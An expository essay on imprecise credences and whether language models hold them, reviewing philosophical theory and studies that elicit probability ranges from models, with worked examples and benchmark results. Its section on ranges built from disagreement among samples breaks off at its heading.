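# Do language models hold imprecise credences, and can evaluations detect them?

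## Imprecise credences and what it would mean for a language model to hold them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. On the standard view, it is a single probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is more likely than not, and should welcome a bet on it at even odds. An imprecise credence requires a set of probabilities to represent it, such as all those from 0.3 to 0.7. In 1854, George Boole doubted that any numerical standard could capture the strength of an expectation, and statisticians, economists and philosophers have since developed a detailed theory of belief without exact numbers.

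Large language models will give a probability for almost any claim on request, and researchers often treat that number as the model's degree of belief. This assumes that the model has degrees of belief at all. Even if it does, a set of probabilities may describe its degree of belief in a proposition better than a single number.

### Two coins

Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Another has never been tossed and comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias. Many people would give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, but for different reasons. For the first coin, the tosses are evidence that the chance of heads is about one half. For the second, 0.5 reflects only the lack of any reason to favour heads over tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the evidence about the two coins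 as equal in balance but different in weight.

Defenders of imprecise credences want the belief itself to register the difference. They represent a believer's opinion by a credal set $P$, each member of which is an ordinary probability function covering every proposition the believer has a view on. The lower probability of a proposition $X$ is the smallest value that the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

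$$\underline{P}(X)=\inf_{p\in P}p(X),\qquad \overline{P}(X)=\sup_{p\in P}p(X).$$

For the fair coin, the set of values for heads is {0.5}, so both bounds are 0.5. For the mystery coin, it may be the whole interval from 0 to 1. The bounds for a proposition $X$ also fix the bounds for its negation, because each probability function in the set assigns not-$X$ one minus the probability it assigns $X$. Someone whose range for rain is 0.2 to 0.6 must therefore have a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for no rain.

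People often picture a credal set as a committee in which each member has an exact opinion and the believer holds only what all the members agree on. A list of probability ranges leaves out some of that agreement. For the mystery coin, heads and tails both get the range 0 to 1, but every member also agrees that the two probabilities sum to 1 and that one head is at least as likely as two heads in a row.

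When new evidence arrives, each committee member updates by the ordinary rule of conditional probability, and the results form the new set. This has two strange consequences. First, a believer who starts with the full range from 0 to 1 on a hypothesis will still have the full range after any inconclusive evidence, because for every number between 0 and 1 there is some starting point that the evidence would move there. Second, learning can widen a range. In one example, someone who knows whether $X$ is true writes the true one of "$X$" and "not $X$" on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, then paints over the markings that tell heads from tails. The coin is tossed and lands with "$X$" facing up, so it has landed heads exactly if $X$ is true, and each committee member must now give heads the probability it gave $X$. For a believer who knew nothing about $X$, the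 range for heads widens from {0.5} to everything between 0 and 1. Philosophers call this dilation, and some count it as an objection to the whole theory.

Dilation also shows that the width of the range is a poor measure of how much evidence a believer has. The range for heads was narrow at the start because of a symmetry in the set-up, not because the believer had a lot of data. Conversely, the range may be wide despite plenty of evidence if two reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased.

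Defenders of precise credences reply that someone can assign 0.5 to heads for both coins and still respond differently to new evidence about each. One more head barely changes a credence based on a hundred tosses. For the mystery coin, someone who starts with a uniform distribution over its possible biases will raise their credence in heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3 after a single head. On this view, conditional probabilities already capture the difference in the weight of evidence, so representing it doesn't require a set of probability functions.

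Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for a difference of this kind in 12 models. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate how strongly the model represents a statement as true. They then probed sentences of the form "Given x, P" and counted how often belief in P survived when x was something the model did not reject. In each of three subject areas, a claim's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in this stability (a median of 39 to 47 per cent across models). In 83.3 per cent of model-subject pairings, among claims with matching probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more, on average, when repeatedly challenged in conversation. So claims with equal probabilities can still differ inside a language model, and a theory with one probability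 per claim can describe that difference. However, the claims were about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words, so the experiment did not compare a known chance with an unknown one.

Many people would rather bet on the fair coin than on the mystery coin, even though the two bets have the same expected value with a credence of 0.5 in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that stability does not justify this preference unless it enters the rule for choosing, which would depart from the orthodox theory as much as credal sets do.

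### What an imprecise credence is not

Several other things also produce a range of numbers, and an evaluation can easily pick up one of them by mistake.

One is a probability distribution over probabilities. Suppose a believer thinks it equally likely that the mystery coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. That sounds like a range, but the believer can average it. With weights $\mu(p)$ on the candidate probabilities,

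$$p^*(X)=\sum_{p}\mu(p)\,p(X),$$

which comes to exactly 0.5 here. If this average is what guides the believer's choices, the credence is precise, however elaborate the route to it.

*Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) argues against the imprecise view. Suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. The evidence seems too unclear to support 0.44 over 0.78, but it is just as unclear whether the right range is 0.2 to 0.8 or 0.2 to 0.80001. A defender of the imprecise view could give up the sharp edges and let some probabilities in the set have more weight than others. Carr replies that such weights amount to a precise believer's uncertainty about which credence the evidence supports. Someone can have a sharp credence of 0.6 and be quite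 unsure that 0.6 is the rational one to have. If Carr is right, a model that answers "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8" might be expressing doubt about whether its own precise credence is rational, rather than reporting a credal set.

Noise in reporting also produces ranges. Isaac Levi distinguished beliefs that are themselves indeterminate from exact beliefs that the believer can access only imperfectly. Language models' reports also vary because software normally picks each word of an answer at random, giving some words a higher chance than others. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) imagines asking a model a hundred times how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and getting 95 per cent most often, with nearly all the other answers between 93 and 97. The gap between the lowest and highest answers is a sampled spread. It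 is a property of the reports, which could all come from a single stable credence of 0.95. Conversely, a model with a wide credal set might have learned to say "50 per cent" every time.

An interval for a quantity is different from an imprecise credence. A forecaster who is 90 per cent confident that a river is between 600 and 900 kilometres long has given two lengths and one exact probability. Anyone with a single probability distribution over lengths can produce such an interval, and a wide one shows only that the distribution is spread out. When an interval comes from a credal set, its endpoints are probabilities, and the proposition can be a yes-or-no matter, such as whether the next coin toss lands heads.

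Finally, some questions are underspecified, meaning they have several reasonable readings and so several correct answers. "Did Georgia's population grow last year?" could be about the country or the American state. A model might assign a probability of 0.9 on one reading and 0.2 on the other, and hold a firm opinion about each. The spread disappears once the question names the place. Rewording a question about the mystery coin would not remove the spread, because the model lacks evidence about the coin.

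### Words and propositions

A language model's most obvious probabilities are the ones it assigns to each token (a word or a piece of a word) as the next one in a text. These differ from credences, which attach to propositions, such as that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. After pre-training, next-token probabilities estimate how the text is likely to continue. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" can all give the same answer, but the model assigns a separate probability to each of these tokens and none to the proposition itself.

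The numbers also depend on a setting that the user controls. The network first computes a score $x_k$ for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ makes the choice of words more or less predictable. Take a model that splits its probability 75 to 25 between "yes" and "no" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the same scores give 90 to 10, and at 2 they give about 63 to 37. Presumably the model has not changed its mind. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, combined with sampling from the full distribution, would remove this distortion. They add that nobody has yet explained why the resulting frequencies should track credences.

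Next-token probabilities might still serve as raw material. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, $as(p)$, and all the ways of dissenting, $ds(p)$, and define the credence as

$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

If assent gets 0.6, dissent gets 0.2 and other replies get the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Keeling and Street consider essentially this formula and reject it. Some replies it discards, such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", express an attitude to the proposition just as "yes" does, and there is no evident way to merge a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the output probabilities, so the formula arbitrarily favours one wording. Hofweber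 and colleagues leave out the hedged replies on purpose. On their account, how strongly a model believes something is separate from how sure it says it is, and a rational speaker makes the two match.

Both sides of this dispute are looking for a single number, and the formula gives one whatever state the model is in. If "yes" and "no" are equally probable for both the fair coin and the mystery coin, it gives 0.5 for each. It also leaves out replies like "there is no way to tell", which an imprecise believer might well give about the mystery coin. A search for imprecise credences therefore has to use other evidence.

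### Whether models have credences at all

Keeling and Street interpret researchers literally when they attribute confidence to models, as claiming that a model has a mental state of the same kind as in people, which helps to cause what it does. They find it plausible that such states exist but consider the evidence inconclusive. They give little weight to a model's own reports, because training on human writing would lead it to talk about confidence whether or not it had such states. Successful reasoning about, say, the layout of a simulated space may depend on degrees of belief or on statistical patterns in language. Probes can recover truth and falsehood from a model's activations at better than chance, but a desire that happened to correlate with the truth could produce the same result, and the internal state might not come in degrees.

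The findings of Dies and colleagues partly address the worry about scale. Their probes returned graded values for single claims and for conditional sentences, and small adjustments were typically enough to make the values jointly coherent (a median of 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject). But the values come from a classifier that the researchers trained and calibrated, so some of their structure may come from the classifier rather than the language model.

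Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model has beliefs depends on its training. On their view, a belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. A model trained only to predict text has internal states that succeed if they help to predict the text, true or not, so none of them is a belief. Later training that rewards truthful answers can give the model beliefs, which are subject to norms of coherence. Their argument for these norms is based on accuracy. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and its score is the sum of the squared distances from the truth (1 for the true one, 0 for the false one), where lower is better. It scores $0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$ whichever is true. A model that gives 0.5 to each scores 0.50, so the incoherent numbers are worse in both cases.

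That argument assumes one number per proposition, so it is not evidence against credal sets. Hofweber and colleagues do raise a problem for any test of coherence, including a test of ranges. Models learn from text that contradicts itself, so an incoherent answer might be a lapse of rationality or a faithful copy of the data, and we cannot tell which from the answer alone.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, want to look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting them from people don't work on it. An experimenter can offer a person a dollar if P or a dollar if Q and see which bet the person takes, or pay for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot collect the money and might not care about it if it could. The paper proposes four standards for counting an internal state as a belief. The state should be accurate on matters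 where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, which includes staying the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. The same method of reading it should work across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. All four standards come in degrees, and none is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had been over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent once the test included sentences with "not" in them, so the probes had not found the model's view of what is true.

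These standards suit a credence expressed by a single readable quantity. To establish a credal set by the same standards, researchers would have to find at least a lower and an upper value that both remain stable under rewording and both affect what the model does.

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that this view requires only the right patterns in behaviour as a whole, not any particular internal counterpart to a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models meet key conditions of several leading theories of mental representation, and also examine whether models have dispositions to act.

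Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn the interpretationist idea into a statistical test. They treat a model's belief about a yes-or-no question as a hidden number that each answer reflects only noisily. They infer the number from the model's answers to some prompts and use it to predict the model's answers to others. If the behaviour has no coherent structure, the predictions fail. They also have to restrict how the number can lead to actions, since with enough freedom a single number could encode any behaviour. Their main restriction is that a higher degree of belief must make the matching action more likely. A hypothesis that uses a set of probabilities instead of a single number can fit a model's behaviour even more easily, so it needs restrictions at least as strict before a good fit is much evidence for it.

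It is not obvious what those restrictions should be. Carr observes that philosophers have no agreed account of how imprecise credences show up in behaviour, or even of whether ordinary people can have them. An imprecise believer might pay at most 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if X is true, and refuse to sell the same ticket for less than 70, or might turn down two successive bets that together guarantee a gain. But these patterns are evidence of imprecision only if precise believers always maximise expected value, and a precise believer who is merely cautious may behave in the same way. Responses to small bonuses are a more promising sign: adding a penny to one of two equally good options should break the tie, but may not settle a choice between options that the believer cannot compare. There are also several competing rules for what a believer should do when the members of the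 set disagree. There is therefore no validated human test that evaluations of language models could adopt.

### Four explanations of the same answers

Suppose a model outputs "50 per cent" for the fair coin and "anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent" for the mystery coin. There are at least four possible explanations. The model may have a credal set, a single probability that it reports with noise, no stable belief about the matter, or a learned way of talking about uncertainty. More than one of these may be true, since noise can blur the ends of a real range and learned phrases can express a real belief.

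The hypothesis that a model has a credal set would gain support if its ranges followed the evidence in cases it has probably not seen before. The ranges should be narrow for known chances and wide for unknown ones, and the range for a claim should be consistent with the range for its negation. Rewording the question should not change the bounds. Dilation would be good evidence because it is so counterintuitive that casual imitation is unlikely to reproduce it. When the painted coin lands with "X" up, the model's range for heads should widen, whereas a believer with a probability of exactly 0.5 for X should stay at 0.5. The ranges should also affect the model's choices, so that adding a small bonus to one option sometimes fails to settle which option it prefers.

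If a model's noisy reports reflect a single probability, its answers should scatter around a centre, and that centre should predict its bets and decisions about as well as any range does. When two options are close, adding a small bonus to one should tip the choice towards it. A larger scatter for the mystery coin would not refute this account, since a model may have an exact credence but report it less reliably in unfamiliar cases.

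A model may lack a stable belief if its answers differ in ways that do not average out. It might settle around 0.3 under one wording and 0.8 under another that means the same, with no number or set inferred from some answers predicting the rest. This is easy to mistake for imprecision, because an observer can treat the lowest and highest answers of any erratic system as the ends of a credal set. Such a range should count as a credal set only if it also predicts something beyond the answers used to construct it.

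Learned talk is the hardest of the four to rule out. People hedge when they write about urns, coins of unknown bias and distant elections, and a model trained on their writing may give ranges wherever such hedging is usual. Keeling and Street quote one team's warning that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person. If a model's ranges were learned talk, they would follow the question's vocabulary and ignore its evidence. For example, the model would give a wide range for a textbook urn and 0.5 for the same problem in an unfamiliar story, but bet the same way in both. If the talk did carry over to new stories and to choices, an interpretationist could accept it as an imprecise credence however the model had learned it, while Herrmann and Levinstein would still want to find the internal state that produces it.

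## Asking a model for a lower and an upper probability

The simplest way to look for an imprecise credence is to ask for one. *Elicitation*, a handbook chapter on imprecise probabilities, sorts most methods for eliciting these probabilities from people into direct numerical estimates, numerical translations of phrases such as "somewhat likely", and judgements about candidate intervals or bounds. In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) tried direct estimates by asking language models for a lower and an upper probability for each possible answer to a question. They then tested whether the gap between them carries information that a single stated confidence lacks.

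One of their examples is the question of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales hosted it together. A model that gives both answers the same probability may know that the two are equally good, or may know nothing about cricket. Narrow probability ranges for both answers would suggest knowledge, and wide ranges would suggest ignorance.

### The prompts

Each method starts from a list of candidate answers, which a multiple-choice question already includes. For an open question, Yang and colleagues first have the model list every answer that could be correct under some reasonable reading.

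To get ranges, they ask for two numbers between 0 and 1 for each answer. They define the lower probability as the smallest the model considers "plausible" and the upper probability as the largest it considers "defensible". They also tell the model that the lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1. This rule follows from the committee picture of a credal set. Each member's probabilities for a complete list of rival answers add up to 1, and no member assigns an answer less than that answer's lower probability, so the lower probabilities cannot exceed 1 in total. By the same reasoning, the upper probabilities must add up to at least 1.

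A program then checks the lower probabilities. If they add up to more than 1, it asks the model the question again until a reply passes. The program does not check the upper probabilities, because the score that Yang and colleagues compute for a whole list of answers depends only on the lower ones.

For single probabilities, they borrow Bruno de Finetti's interpretation of a probability as a fair betting price. The model states the most it would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if a given answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The prices have to add up to exactly one dollar, since anyone willing to buy and sell at other prices can end up losing money whatever the answer. For example, someone who pays 60 cents and 55 cents for tickets on the only two possible answers spends $1.15 to collect $1. The program repeats the question until the prices obey the rule, and then computes their entropy,

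$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y),$$

which is zero when one ticket costs the full dollar and highest when all the prices are equal. Yang and colleagues tell the model to allow for several readings of the question and several correct answers, so they treat high entropy as a sign of an underspecified question. No money changes hands, so the bet is only a way of wording the request.

Their other prompt elicits possibility scores. The model rates how plausible each answer is, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully plausible, and how plausible it is that the correct answer is missing from the list. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so the model can give "none of the above" a high score without lowering the others. Suppose the listed answers score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and a missing answer scores 0.1. Dividing by the largest score gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the measure of imprecision is the second-largest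 of these, 0.5. Each rescaled score acts as an upper probability, and an answer's lower probability is one minus the highest rescaled score among its rivals. The leading answer's probability therefore ranges from 0.5 to 1, a width of 0.5, and no other event has a wider range.

Yang and colleagues also form ranges from the disagreement among several models or repeated runs, without asking any model for a range.

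### From ranges to a score

For a single answer $y$, the measure of imprecision is the width of its range, $\overline{P}(y)-\underline{P}(y)$. For a whole list of answers, it is the width of the widest range that any event has, counting combined events such as "the answer is A or B". Each extra answer doubles the number of events, so Yang and colleagues use an upper limit that is easier to compute:

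$$\max_{E}\left[\overline{P}(E)-\underline{P}(E)\right]\le 1-\sum_{y}\underline{P}(y).$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a range of 0.4 to 0.7, B a range of 0.1 to 0.3, and C a range of 0.1 to 0.4. The widths are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. The lower probabilities add up to 0.6, so the limit on width for the whole list is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the probability that the model has not assigned to any particular answer. If all of it went to A, the probability of A would be 0.8, but the model has capped A at 0.7. B and C are also capped below the 0.5 that each could otherwise reach. The widest range is therefore 0.3, since a pair such as "A or B" is the negation of the remaining answer and has a range of the same width.

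The limit can also be above zero when the model's probabilities are precise. Suppose a model gives exact probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the listed answers, and leaves 0.2 for the chance that the right answer is not on the list. Every range has zero width, but the limit is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Checking that the upper probabilities add up to at least 1 would rule out this reply, but the program does not do so. For open questions, where the model writes the list itself, the score may therefore mix imprecision with doubt about the list. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem when they predict errors by using only the width for the answer that the model chose.

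### An experiment with controlled noise

For most questions, nobody knows how wide a model's range ought to be. Yang and colleagues therefore built a task in which they could vary the noise and the model's knowledge separately. They took a string of letters, moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and moved the last letter to the front. APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. They then changed each letter to lower case with probability $p$, which might produce RnCCy. They gave GPT-5-mini examples of strings before and after these changes, and it had to work out the rule and apply it to a new string.

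The noise is like the fair coin. However many examples a model sees, it can't predict which letters will be in lower case next time, but if it knows the rule, it can calculate the odds. If $p$ is 0.25, for instance, a four-letter answer stays entirely in capitals with probability $0.75^4$, or about 0.32. The rule is more like the mystery coin, because examples provide evidence about it. If ranges represent missing knowledge, they should narrow with more examples and stay the same width with more noise.

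Yang and colleagues ran each setting 25 times, with five sets of examples and five random seeds for each set. They ignored capitals when marking the answers, so the noise could affect the model's accuracy only by making the rule harder to learn. In one experiment they fixed the number of examples at 80 and raised $p$ from 0 to 0.5. Ordinary stated uncertainty (one minus the model's stated confidence) and the entropy of the betting prices both rose roughly in proportion to the noise. The reported ranges kept almost the same width, while the possibility scores were somewhat sensitive to noise. In another experiment they fixed $p$ at 0.25 and increased the number of examples to 80. The model's ranges narrowed in step with its falling error rate, but its ordinary stated uncertainty did not fall.

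Noise lowered GPT-5-mini's stated confidence without widening its ranges, so the ranges are not just that confidence in another format. The result also counts against the simplest form of learned talk, in which a model hedges more whenever its material looks messy.

However, a believer with precise credences could produce the same pattern. They might start with a probability distribution over many possible rules and concentrate it on one of them as examples arrive. Asked for a range of plausible probabilities, they could report the spread of that distribution, even though averaging over it gives an exact credence. Also, some credal sets would not narrow, because one that starts with the full range from 0 to 1 keeps that range until the evidence is conclusive.

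The model could also be narrowing its range by imitating people, who usually sound surer when they have seen more examples. One control would be to show it the same pair of strings 80 times. The prompt would be just as long but would contain hardly any more evidence than a single example, so the range should stay wide if it depends on the evidence.

### Predicting wrong answers

Yang and colleagues then tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on real questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and from MAQA and AmbigQA, which contain open questions, some of them underspecified. For the main comparison, they used only questions with one correct answer. They sampled 200 examples from each dataset and repeated each experiment five times.

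They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The figures below are averages, with the standard deviation across the five repeats after the ± sign.

| Model and questions | Width of the reported range | Ordinary stated confidence |
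|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.862 ± 0.008 | 0.859 ± 0.019 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.771 ± 0.006 | 0.758 ± 0.019 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.771 ± 0.004 | 0.776 ± 0.014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.786 ± 0.029 | 0.733 ± 0.022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.730 ± 0.009 | 0.689 ± 0.026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.713 ± 0.019 | 0.669 ± 0.021 |

For GPT-5, ranges add little or nothing. The difference on MMLU-Pro is 0.003, well within the spread, and ordinary confidence does slightly better on AmbigQA. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranges do better by 0.041 to 0.053 on all three sets of questions. If the repeats are independent, each of those gains is a little over three times its standard error and so is unlikely to be due to chance.

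Part of the gain may come from making the model consider every candidate answer, rather than from the ranges themselves. The ordinary prompt covers only the answer the model has chosen. Yang and colleagues also tested a single-number method in which the model gives its four best answers with a confidence for each, and only the confidence in the top one counts. This method scored 0.765, 0.703 and 0.670 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reduces the advantage of ranges to about 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. With GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, it scored 0.873, higher than ranges did. The betting prices would have been a closer comparison, because they cover the whole list, as ranges do, but with one number per answer. Yang and colleagues do not report them for this task.

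They used the betting prices mainly to detect underspecified questions, and the entropy of the prices did this better than the alternatives they tried. On MAQA, it even did better than asking the model directly how likely the question was to be underspecified. When questions could be both underspecified and hard, multiplying the entropy by the imprecision score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods.

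Yang and colleagues also compared their scores with a reference that other researchers had built from a large body of text. The reference estimates how probable each answer to a question is from how often the answer and question occur together. The further a model's own distribution of answers is from the reference, the more the model presumably has left to learn. The range score tracked this gap more closely than ordinary confidence did. The entropy of the betting prices tracked how spread out the reference itself was. Given two questions, it ranked the one with the more varied answers higher 73 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the entropy of the model's own predictions. These results support the idea that ranges and prices measure different things, but the range score in this test is the one for the whole list, and doubt about the list can inflate it.

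### Does a useful range show an imprecise belief?

A range that predicts errors helps people decide whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't establish that the model believes a set of probabilities. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, show how a range can be useful without reflecting such a belief. They trained a small language model to turn another model's forecast into a probability distribution over the chance of the event. Their training data came from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket and included human forecasts as well as outcomes.

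Two of their example distributions, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), both have an average of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.20, so the second represents much more doubt about the exact chance. The variance of these distributions predicted forecasting errors more reliably than the forecasting model's own stated confidence did. But the small model has no access to the forecasting model's internal state, and it learned how wide to make its distributions largely from how much human forecasts varied. The variance of its distributions can therefore predict another model's errors without measuring what that model believes.

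The theory of imprecise credences doesn't quite lead us to expect that wider ranges will go with more errors. Someone who guesses "heads" for the fair coin will be wrong half the time, although the range for heads has no width. Guesses about the mystery coin may be wrong no more often. Wider ranges go with more errors in Yang and colleagues' main comparison partly because they restricted it to questions with a single correct answer, where a model that knows enough can always be right. Questions that mixed known chances with unknown ones would be a better test, because a model's ranges could then be narrow for propositions about which it is bound to make many mistakes.

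Width is also mathematically tied to ordinary confidence. Because probabilities stop at 1, a range centred on 0.95 can be at most 0.1 wide, while one centred on 0.5 can be up to 1 wide. A model that picked widths without regard to the evidence would therefore still tend to give narrow ranges to answers it was sure of. The letter experiment is somewhat reassuring, because widths did not grow there even though stated confidence fell. To check for this effect in the question-answering results, researchers would have to compare answers whose ranges share a midpoint and see whether width is still informative.

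Satisfying the rule about lower probabilities is weak evidence of coherence, because the program keeps asking until a reply satisfies it. If a device gave three answers random lower probabilities, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, one in six of its replies would satisfy the rule, so the program would accept one after six attempts on average. How often a model's first reply satisfies the rule would be more informative.

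A model can also pass the check and still contradict itself. Suppose it gives A a range of 0.1 to 0.9, and gives B and C 0.4 to 0.5 each. The lower probabilities add up to 0.9 and the upper ones to 1.9, so both sums are acceptable. But if B and C each have a probability of at least 0.4, the probability of A cannot exceed 0.2, so a believer who had thought through the rest of the list would not give A an upper probability of 0.9.

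A prompt that defines a smallest plausible and a largest defensible probability strongly suggests that the two should differ, although a model can reply with identical numbers. Any model that follows instructions will therefore produce ranges, whatever its state of belief. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model interprets the prompts correctly and that its stated uncertainty is approximately rational, and that they cannot fully verify the second assumption. They also found that models' choices of answer matched the maximin rule, which picks the answer with the highest lower probability, more often than the other rules they tried. This is evidence that the ranges are linked to the choices, but the link needs separate scrutiny.

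*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies learned communication style as the main weakness of all methods that rely on a model's stated confidence. Research on where that stated confidence comes from might help. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes confidence read off the probabilities of the answer's tokens from confidence that results from a separate evaluation of the answer. It calls the separate evaluation "second-order", a term Yang and colleagues use for uncertainty about a probability. A model could evaluate its answer separately and still arrive at a single exact number.

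### Ranges in risk estimates

Researchers who use models to estimate risks also ask them for ranges, usually by adapting methods designed for human experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a protocol that asks for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. That confidence assigns one exact probability to the interval, so a single distribution could account for the whole reply. The prompt in Yang and colleagues' study doesn't ask for this confidence, so the reply could express a credal set, but "plausible" and "defensible" then have no definite standard.

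Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the protocol to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the harm they cause. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but the models expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI systems. The human experts disagreed more as the AI became more capable. This is some evidence that models' ranges do not widen enough when evidence is scarce, if the human experts are a good guide to how much uncertainty is warranted.

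In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared models' ranges with true values. They took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI agent's success rate, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other results and to each give a plausibility range. The panels estimated well, with average errors between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. But the ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated confidence intervals. The panellists did not say how confident they were in their ranges, so there is no stated confidence level to compare those percentages with. The results still show that a model can estimate a rate well without giving a reliable range for it.

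A success rate also has a true value, so these ranges are more like intervals for the length of a river than like credal sets. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) is a purer example, since it evaluates confidence intervals for numerical answers. It includes a method that builds the intervals directly from the model's next-token probabilities. The method adds whole numbers to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a target such as 90 per cent.

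Lorenz and Fritz also found large differences in how often models express uncertainty. They reran the cyberattack questions from Murray and colleagues' study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and had another model classify the written explanations. The human experts expressed substantive uncertainty in about 66 per cent of their explanations, GPT-5.1 in about 95 per cent, and Opus 4.1 in about 31 per cent. Both models had the same briefing material and roles, and both gave answers close to the human medians on the probability questions. It would be surprising if GPT-5.1 were really uncertain three times as often as Opus 4.1. Differences in learned style are a simpler explanation, and they could affect the width of a model's ranges as easily as the wording of its explanations.

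### Asking first whether a probability is exact

Survey researchers can ask people for a range of probabilities without assuming that they have one in mind. For *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities* (2019), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari added questions to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Interviewers asked people without dementia for the percentage chance that they would develop it, then asked whether they had given an exact number or had rounded or approximated it. Anyone who had rounded could give a more exact number or a range, such as "between 30 and 40 percent". People who had answered "don't know" because they were unsure of the chances could also give a range.

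Of the 1,255 people in the analysis, 49.2 per cent ended up with a single probability and 46.5 per cent with a range, while the rest gave answers that fit neither group. About three in ten of those with a single probability had rounded it at first. Only the follow-up questions distinguish rounding from imprecision, because someone who says "30 per cent" may mean 28 or may mean anything from 20 to 40.

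The median range was 20 percentage points wide. More than a quarter of the ranges were exactly 10 points wide, and at least a tenth were 80 points wide or more. When the interviewers followed up, 47.6 per cent of the people who had first answered 50 per cent had a range, almost the same share as in the whole sample, so that answer was not a sign of unusual imprecision. More educated people were more likely to give ranges, so imprecision did not simply reflect difficulty with the question.

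Of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, about 31 per cent gave a range that did not contain the number. Another 78 people volunteered a range at the start, and when the interviewers asked them for a single number, over 90 per cent chose one inside that range. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the first number as a quick and possibly mistaken report, and the later range as the true belief. They call this a working assumption because they cannot observe how people arrive at their answers. If a language model gave a probability and then a range that excluded it, the mismatch might also come from a noisy report, or it might mean that the model had no stable belief.

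Giustinelli and colleagues also warn that people's willingness to answer in a given format does not show that their beliefs have that form. Their warning is about surveys that accept only single numbers, but it applies equally to a prompt that requires both a lower and an upper probability.

Their questions would be easy to adapt to models. A researcher could ask for a probability, then ask whether it is exact or approximate, and only then invite the model to give either a number or a range. The test should include both known and unknown chances. If a model called its 0.5 exact for the fair coin and gave a range for the mystery coin, it would have distinguished the two cases without being asked for two numbers. A model that gave ranges for both would probably be following a habit.

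A model could still infer from the follow-up question that a range might be welcome. To avoid this, a researcher could adapt the handbook's last group of methods, in which people judge candidate bounds. The researcher could propose one probability at a time, each in a separate conversation, and ask whether it is too low, too high or defensible given the evidence. If the model accepted everything from 0.3 to 0.6 and rejected the rest, the researcher could assemble a range without asking the model to state one. A model with a single credence of 0.45 might also accept nearby values, so the researcher would again need to compare its answers about the coins. For the fair coin, the model should reject everything except values very close to 0.5.

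## Ranges built from disagreement among samples, adapters and models

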